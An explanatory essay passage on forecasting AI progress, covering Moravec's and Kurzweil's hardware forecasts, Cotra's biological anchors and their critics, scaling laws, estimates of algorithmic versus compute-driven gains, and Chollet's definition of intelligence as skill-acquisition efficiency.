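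In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled raising his estimate of the brain's computing power from $10^{12}$ operations a second in 1974 to $10^{13}$ in the mid-1980s and $10^{14}$ in the 1990s. His predicted date for an affordable machine with that much power hardly changed. In the 1980s he expected a 10,000-dollar computer to match his estimate by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he expected a 1,000-dollar computer to match the higher estimate by about 2030, because prices had fallen faster than before.

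Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted cheap machines of this power in the 2020s. The RTX 4090 gaming card, which has about this power, sold for $1,599 in 2022, or roughly $900 in 1998 dollars. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, and the card needs a computer around it, but those are small errors for a forecast made 24 years ahead.

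Moravec argued that fifty years of AI had produced machines that barely matched an insect because, for thirty of those years, AI programs had run on computers of unchanged power. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout. As funding shrank and research groups multiplied, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1 MIPS machine cost them a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the middle of that decade. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to transcribe speech, read print and drive across the country.

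Chess is his best evidence, because its prestige kept chess programs on the fastest machines, and their ratings climbed steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stalled. He also used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power, but this argument is much weaker. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a human, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, and if the estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

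The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, suspected a selection effect in which many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those problems seemed to be limited by computer speed. They had instead chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, where a faster machine would not necessarily help. Hanson also asked why, if computing power per researcher determined the rate of progress, the field shouldn't fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

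In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations achieve full AI in year 20 if the price of computing halves every year. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error. This concedes that computing power determines the rate of progress only while enough people are experimenting, since the algorithms come from their experiments. Hanson's point about knowledge, though, looks weaker than it did in 1998, because networks now extract knowledge from text instead of relying on programmers to type it in, and the amount they extract depends heavily on computing power.

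The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a bolder forecast in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). He predicted that a 1,000-dollar computer would match the brain by around 2020, at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, and that people would have largely mastered the software for intelligence by 2029. He called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning brains in ever finer detail, eventually with microscopic robots in the bloodstream, and copying their methods.

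The hardware did not arrive when Kurzweil predicted. Two years after his date, the RTX 4090 delivered a two-hundredth of the speed he predicted and cost more than 1,000 dollars. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to one of his books, gives a lower figure of $10^{16}$ calculations a second by around 2023, which was still about a hundred times too high. Language models came from training on text, not from brain scans as he had expected. If a machine does pass the Turing test by 2029, as he still predicts, it will mostly be for reasons other than the ones he gave. In that test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Kurzweil told Science Friday that most people now expected a machine to pass it sooner than 2029.

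### Running a mind and training one

Both men predicted when computers would be powerful enough to *run* a mind. Training one is a separate task that usually takes much more computation. Suppose a language model has $10^{12}$ parameters. Producing a word takes about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, so running the model at ten words a second takes $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, well within what a single chip can do. Training takes about three times as much computation per word, because the backward pass needs twice the work of the forward pass, and the model might train on $10^{13}$ words. The total is $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, enough to run the finished model at the same pace for about 95,000 years.

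Moravec did consider training. He imagined factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power, which would do the learning once and copy the results into many robots. A machine 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for the brain would perform about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a year, not far below what it took to train the language models of the early 2020s. But he forecast a date only for the robot's computer.

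The closest human equivalent of training is growing up. Thirty years of it take a brain about $10^{24}$ FLOP at Carlsmith's middle estimate, as in Byrnes's calculation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (June 2025). On these figures GPT-4 used as much computing as twenty people do in growing up, but the result depends almost entirely on the estimate for the brain:

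| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of it (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$, Carlsmith's low end | $10^{22}$ | 2,000 |
| $10^{15}$, his middle estimate | $10^{24}$ | 20 |
| $10^{17}$, his high end | $10^{26}$ | 0.2 |

Developers have since trained models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, which exceeds even the high end. A site with 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in under an hour and a half at peak speed.

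Few people thought GPT-4 was as generally intelligent as an adult. Unless the high estimates are right, a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough for the method OpenAI used, though it might be enough for a better one. The comparison also treats a newborn's brain as an untrained network, but evolution had already shaped that brain. If its structure at birth contains a lot of what a person needs, then thirty years of childhood and youth are only the last part of a much longer training process that includes evolution.

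### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra handled this uncertainty by making several estimates and weighting them. Her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy estimates when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the calculation.

She began with the training compute that such a model would need using the methods of 2020. Her six estimates, or anchors, differ by thirteen orders of magnitude:

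| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain does by age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
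| Long horizon | Feedback after days to decades | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The lifetime figure is 10,000 times the product of speed and time. Cotra raised it because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because companies could already afford the lower figure but had not produced anything transformative.

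The three horizon anchors have 65% of the weight. They assume a network that does about as much arithmetic as a brain in each "subjective second", meaning the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The training compute is then roughly

$$C = F \times H \times N$$

where $F$ is the FLOP per subjective second, $N$ is the number of data points, which grows with the number of parameters, and $H$ is the number of subjective seconds in each data point. Cotra calls $H$ the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A network predicting the next word gets its answer at once, but one learning to run a company might have to wait years. Nobody knows how much of general intelligence requires the slow kind of feedback, and the choice of $H$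 moves the answer from $10^{32}$ to $10^{37}$.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, with nervous systems on average no more powerful than a nematode worm's. A total of $10^{41}$ FLOP over roughly $10^{16}$ seconds works out to about $10^4$ FLOP/s per animal.

She then projected how much training compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years and that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for the same result every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these trends increase effective compute, the product of training compute and the gain in algorithmic efficiency, by a factor of about $1.32 \times 1.32 \times 1.41 \approx 2.5$ a year.

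She compared the requirement with what developers could afford and got a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with about an 8% chance before 2030 and a 22% chance that it would not happen by 2100. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would close that gap in 28 years, which roughly accounts for her date.

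### Where the forecast went wrong

By 2026 a date in the 2050s looked late to most people who make such forecasts. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, went back over the model that year to find out why. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a comparison that John Crox made with Epoch AI's data, in which effective compute grew 10.7 times a year against an expected 3.6. Over five years the difference compounds:

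$$\left(\frac{10.7}{3.6}\right)^5 \approx 230$$

Developers therefore ended the five years with about 230 times as much effective compute as the model implied. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had expected to add about 30% a year but which added 200%. This difference alone accounts for a factor of $(3.0/1.3)^5 \approx 65$. The 230 is less certain, because Alexander also gives 3.6 as the *actual* yearly growth of hardware before algorithms. The repeated number could be a coincidence or an error, but it doesn't affect the factor of 65.

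Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers that implied progress of nearly 70% a year. She used a lower rate because researchers can't tune their methods directly for a transformative model that does not yet exist. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the eleven orders of magnitude take less than eleven years, which points to 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model.

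Alexander counts this in the model's favor, since correcting one or two numbers brings its date into line with what forecasters now expect. But forecasters could be wrong. A proper test would be whether transformative AI arrives as effective compute reaches one of the anchors, and so far only the lowest is within reach. If GPT-3's compute is multiplied by 10.7 for each year after 2020, it passes the lifetime anchor's $10^{28}$ in late 2024 and the short-horizon anchor's $10^{32}$ in late 2028. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had happened by the end of 2024. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only a 5% probability, so this is weak evidence against her model, but 2028 will be more informative if growth continues at that pace.

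### Whether the anchors mean anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had argued in 2021 that the anchors were irrelevant because brains and computers use their resources differently, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find a new method long before they could afford Cotra's brute-force one, and thought the new method might not even involve the quantities in her formula. He added that her date fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

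Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He reads it as a soft upper bound on AI timelines. He argues that by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will have either done so or found a cheaper way, so an unforeseen method would bring the date forward. He also thinks the comparison with Moravec doesn't discredit the model, because Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level machines between 2010 and 2020 looks good to him next to the usual view that they were nowhere near.

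Yudkowsky replied that brute force provides no bound unless it works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. That now looks wrong, because later models are far more capable than GPT-4. But he was talking about the exact GPT design, and developers have since added other kinds of training to text prediction.

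In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra calls her probabilities "a rough central estimate", because she thought the reasons for an earlier date and for a later one roughly balanced. She did not offer 2050 mainly as an upper bound, which is how Karnofsky reads it. On his reading, the model is not twenty years off, because an upper bound of 2050 is compatible with 2030. His own median was later still, around 2060.

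The evolution anchor is an especially doubtful upper bound. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objected that the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived, which could add many orders of magnitude. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy available to living things to calculate ceilings of $2 \times 10^{40}$ and $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. These ceilings cover only the animals' own computing, so they don't resolve Sempere's objection.

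The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the model added little but complexity to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper forever, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, including the amount evolution used. Alexander seems right to reply that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one still required working out *when* there would be enough computing. Nostalgebraist's better objection, made almost in passing, was that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

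A rejoinder to Alexander's review soon appeared on Yudkowsky's behalf. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is off by a factor of about two. Some errors cancel, so a product of five such guesses is typically off by a factor of about five. It fails if even one guess has no connection with the thing being estimated. Nematodes accounted for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. According to the rejoinder, this suggests that the method had lost its connection with reality, which casts doubt on the other anchors too. Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. This shows that the extremes had little effect on the date, but it is no reason to trust the middle anchor.

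The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has already arrived. Starting in 2024, companies made large gains by letting models compute for longer on each question. Alexander considers this a change in a mostly smooth trend, too small to count as a new paradigm. The rejoinder argues that it changed how computing turns into ability, the one thing Cotra relied on. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times its predecessor's. Yudkowsky was closer on the date if today's forecasters are right, but Cotra was closer on how AI would advance, since the gains still come from large neural networks and a great deal of computing.

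Alexander seems to be mistaken in ruling out the shortest horizon on the grounds that models can already do tasks that take people hours. Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback a network gets during training, not the length of task it can do afterwards. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word now handle hours-long tasks, which if anything supports the short-horizon anchor.

Some later forecasts still use effective compute but no longer base their estimates on the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Model predicts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute needed to reach that point from the length of coding tasks that existing models can complete. This avoids guessing how animal nervous systems, such as a worm's, relate to the problem, but it assumes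 that the trend in task length will continue.

### Elephants, whales and worms

Humans are the most intelligent animals but do not have the largest brains, so brain size alone does not determine intelligence. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total of about 86 billion. Nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with some 16 billion in a human's, so humans rank above elephants when only cortical neurons are counted. But in the same year, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, about twice as many as a human. Ravens have only about 2 billion neurons in the whole brain, yet they are among the best animal problem-solvers.

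These comparisons are loose, because neuron counts leave out synapses and firing rates, and nobody has tested a pilot whale the way psychologists test people. A whale also has no hands and can't write anything down, whereas a person learns from thousands of years of other people's discoveries. A human who grew up alone would have as many neurons as anyone else but would not get far in mathematics. That is a good reason to doubt that hardware alone predicts ability, in animals or machines.

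Nobody has reproduced the full behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, even with a map of its 302 neurons, which is reason to doubt that a wiring diagram and enough computing would together yield a working mind. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or whether a signal excites or quiets the next cell. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch.

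BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects 136 detailed simulated neurons to a simulated body, which wriggles towards food much as a real worm does. Its builders had to tune the connection strengths to match recordings of real neurons, and crawling towards food is a small part of what a real worm can do.

Other researchers have had some success simulating a much bigger brain, that of an adult fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connections among the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons, along with predictions of which chemical each neuron uses to signal. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simple spiking model. When they activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that a real fly uses to begin feeding.

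These projects had more than enough computing power but lacked the measurements they needed. By Moravec's conversion, a 100-MIPS robot of the 1990s had the computing power of a housefly with 100,000 neurons, more than 25 years before anyone could use a fly's wiring to predict how it starts feeding. Failing to copy a worm does not prove that engineers can't match it by other means, and a robot that finds food would be easy enough to build.

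## Did the last decade's gains come from computing power or from new algorithms?

Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because she expected algorithms to improve slowly. By the usual estimates, better algorithms and more computing power have contributed about equally to recent gains. That split is uncertain, because most of the algorithmic improvement that researchers can trace came from a few changes that help mainly when a lot of computing power is used, and better training data may explain much of the rest.

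### A billion times more arithmetic

AlexNet, the image classifier whose victory in a 2012 contest started the present boom, took about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about a billion times as much. The table shows how long a single Nvidia B200 chip running at peak speed would take to train each model, based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

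| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 4 minutes |
| The first transformer | 2017 | $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 1 hour |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 11 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 5 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 330 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 7,900 years |

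Across 428 notable models since 2010, the computing power used for training has grown by a factor of 4.4 or 4.7 a year (Epoch AI gives both figures). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth for leading language models since 2020 at a factor of 5 a year.

Most of this growth came from spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year, and since 2023 each dollar has bought about 1.5 times more chip performance every year, which together give growth of roughly 5 times a year. A budget that grows 3.5 times a year is more than 500 times larger after five years, so it can't go on for long. Developers have also made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach nine months by around 2027 and thinks even longer ones would make little economic sense.

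### What a lower loss costs

Researchers can predict fairly well how extra computing affects a language model's loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from too little text. The fitted values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

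Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a bigger model and more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only about one token per parameter. By Hoffmann's formula for loss, the shortage of text added 0.25 to Gopher's loss, while the shortage of parameters added only 0.05. Hoffmann's team then used a similar amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text. The loss formula gives 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla also beat Gopher on tests of ability.

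When a developer divides the budget in the best way, the loss above the floor $E$ shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$, where $C$ is training compute. Halving it takes about 90 times as much computing. Equal steps down in the loss therefore cost more and more:

| Loss | Compute needed (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ | |
| 2.0 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 6 |
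| 1.9 | $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 13 |
| 1.8 | $9 \times 10^{25}$ | 67 |
| 1.7 | $5 \times 10^{32}$ | 6 million |

The last row is so extreme because 1.7 is almost at the floor, and nobody knows exactly where the floor is. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they put it at about 1.8, in which case no amount of computing would reach the last two rows. The computing required rises steeply even without a floor. Kaplan's 2020 power law has none, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses it to show that the reciprocal of the loss grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Halving the loss would then take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computing.

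### Loss and ability

To predict text well, a model has to learn whatever helps, including grammar, facts and some reasoning, so a lower loss has usually come with wider ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The paper's central estimate is that ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 points, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

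A language model's loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are either easy to predict or one of several reasonable choices. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard calculation, and that a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to nearly 100%. Its average loss falls by only $\ln(100)/1000$, or about 0.005. A model could therefore learn to do such calculations with hardly any change in its loss. Its loss could also fall just because it got better at predicting other tokens.

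Ability does not always improve smoothly either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, tasks on which larger models do worse, and networks that first memorise their examples and begin to generalise only much later in training. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, not how well it will do at useful tasks.

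Researchers also measure the loss on text similar to the training text. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones that matter for general intelligence.

### How much less computing an old result takes

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that they need less computing power to reach a given result. By 2019, for example, researchers could train a network as accurate as AlexNet with 44 times less computing power than AlexNet needed. Effective compute counts both hardware and these savings, so a developer with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

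The best-known estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared hundreds of models and concluded that the computing needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The Rosetta Stone study uses the capability score instead of the loss. Ho and his co-authors first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has one training recipe, so differences within it should come from computing alone. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They then worked out how fast the leading models' scores were rising beyond what extra computing could explain, and got 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of

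$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The range for this figure runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Each family has only four models, and because 0.168 is part of an exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, which later experiments put in doubt.

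Other estimates are no firmer. The 2024 paper assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given moment, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. A simpler approach compares models of similar ability to see how their training compute falls over time, but this can give absurd results when there are few models. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would make a year's progress $5^{12}$, or 244 million times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and admits that the number might change from day to day.

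Several published estimates put algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one of them concerns the cost of running a model rather than training it.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, methods account for 41% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve sixfold, their share is 53%. Across the full range of 1 to 50 times a year for methods, their share runs from zero to 71%.

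### A few changes did most of the work

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT's FutureTech research group, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablation, replacing one component of a model with an older version and measuring how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same loss. They did this for the curve that converts each unit's input to its output, the method of tracking word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, and the rules for adjusting parameters during training.

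Most of these improvements saved less than a factor of 2, and their savings overlapped. When the team multiplied the separate savings, including the one from replacing an older type of network called an LSTM, they got a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

They then tested whether the savings grow with scale. An LSTM processes a passage one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can draw directly on every earlier word. They trained both at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters. The loss above the floor shrank as $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers and $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs, where $C$ is the computing used. At those rates, halving this excess takes about 1,700 times the computing for a transformer and about 31,000 times for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage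 grows about 18-fold with each halving. By contrast, a transformer without the main refinements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one.

The other change that matters more at large scale is Hoffmann's advice to train smaller models on more text. Kaplan's earlier work had favoured bigger models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's cuts the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.75 for a model like GPT-2 and 4 for Google's much larger PaLM.

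For a typical training budget of 2023, about $10^{22}$ FLOP, Gundlach's team extrapolated these savings:

- LSTM to transformer: 352 times
- Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's: 3.7 times
- Everything else they considered: 2.6 times

The product is about 3,360, and the first two items make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000 to be explained is 6.5 times as large, and that remaining factor may come from better data, other inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

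If they are right, much of the progress that researchers had attributed to a steady flow of new ideas came from running a few old ideas on bigger machines. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the study, calculates that methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 given the actual growth in computing, but would have improved 155-fold if developers had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP.

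The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach's team considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of 2, so by that measure there is no yearly progress.

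The exact figures are not very reliable. The largest LSTM experiments used under $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the team extrapolated the curve to budgets five orders of magnitude larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to about 36,000, and a less careful way of making the change gives a much wider range. Gundlach and colleagues also had far less published advice on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The broader finding is more reliable, because the same two changes still made up most of the total when the team varied the exponents.

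The study stops at 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks, though they also cost more to run.

### What a small budget can miss

Forethought gives a hypothetical example of a method that reduces the computing needed by a factor of 2 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 1,000 at $10^{25}$. If the saving follows a power law, it grows by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in computing. A laboratory limited to $10^{15}$ FLOP might easily dismiss the method, because careful tuning of the old one could save as much. It would prefer a rival method that saves a factor of 4 at every scale, even though the new method would overtake the rival at around $10^{16}$ FLOP.

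Real training budgets are larger than $10^{15}$ FLOP, which a B200 performs in half a second. The first transformer took about as much computation as a B200 does in an hour. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, close to that amount, one group of researchers estimates the transformer's advantage over LSTMs at 20 to 50 times. The most valuable change in Gundlach's record was therefore visible with an amount of computation that a student can now afford.

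A method that does worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale would be much harder to find. Gundlach's team raises this possibility without giving an example. Reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, may come close. A model too weak to solve any problems has no successes to strengthen, so an early test on a small model could make the method look useless. Forethought thinks this is likely but has found no conclusive evidence.

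Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is at large scale. Some researchers have found that filtering out poor text helps small models but hurts large ones, which have the capacity to learn from nearly any text. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

This complicates the idea of a hardware overhang, because researchers may need powerful computers to recognise the right algorithm. If there is a missing idea, somebody may already have published it with unimpressive results.

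### The Bitter Lesson and the small models

The computer scientist Richard Sutton had reached a similar view from the history of the field, writing in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Most chess researchers of the 1990s had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced the edges and cylinders that programmers had specified.

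Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. Building in human knowledge helps over the few years of a project but stops helping over a longer period, while computing gets cheaper and methods that can use more of it keep improving.

Sutton's essay recommends search and learning, which are themselves algorithms, because they keep improving with more computing, as the transformer did in Gundlach's experiments. The essay therefore doesn't mean, as people sometimes assume, that algorithms don't matter. His explanation fits the recent past less well, because he credits the falling price of computation, whereas since 2020 developers have gained more from increased spending. His examples also come from fields where computers could generate practice games or learn from plenty of recordings and images, so they are a weaker guide to problems where good data is scarce.

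Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* supports the opposite view. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B, from the research lab Hooker then led, outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach notes that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public ranking of models.

Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the point, since a small model can train on far more text. Llama-3 8B has a twenty-second of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its training compute, because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. BLOOM was easy to beat because it was trained on only about two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon than for Llama, 1.88 against 1.95, so Llama's win over Falcon must have come from something the formula leaves out, such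 as better text or better training. Size still helped within Llama 3, since the 70-billion-parameter model Meta released at the same time did better than the 8B one.

Better training text is a plausible source of the gains. Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two would give.

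The experiment probably overstates the importance of data. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, and many improvements to training recipes are meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small run can't show. Still, Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than old algorithms running at larger scale.

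Some of that better data comes from other models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT. Training it took only 3% as much computing, not counting what Google had already used to train BERT.

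## How can general intelligence be measured in a machine?

Researchers can rank machines by general ability when the gap is wide, but they have no agreed way to measure the size of the gap. Training compute and loss are easy to measure, but they predict success on unfamiliar tasks poorly. The main alternatives are to measure how efficiently a system learns, to average its performance over every possible environment, or to adapt the methods psychologists use on people. The same machine can score very differently on these measures.

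### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a machine's skill at one task doesn't show that it can learn others. Skill is better evidence in people, because a person who plays chess well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A machine's developers can build knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply unlimited training data. Given enough data, even a lookup table could play a video game by finding the stored situation most like the present one and copying the action that worked there. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

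Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The average runs over a chosen set of tasks $T$. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. $C$ is a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The fraction is generalization difficulty ($GD$) divided by the sum of priors ($P$) and experience ($E$).

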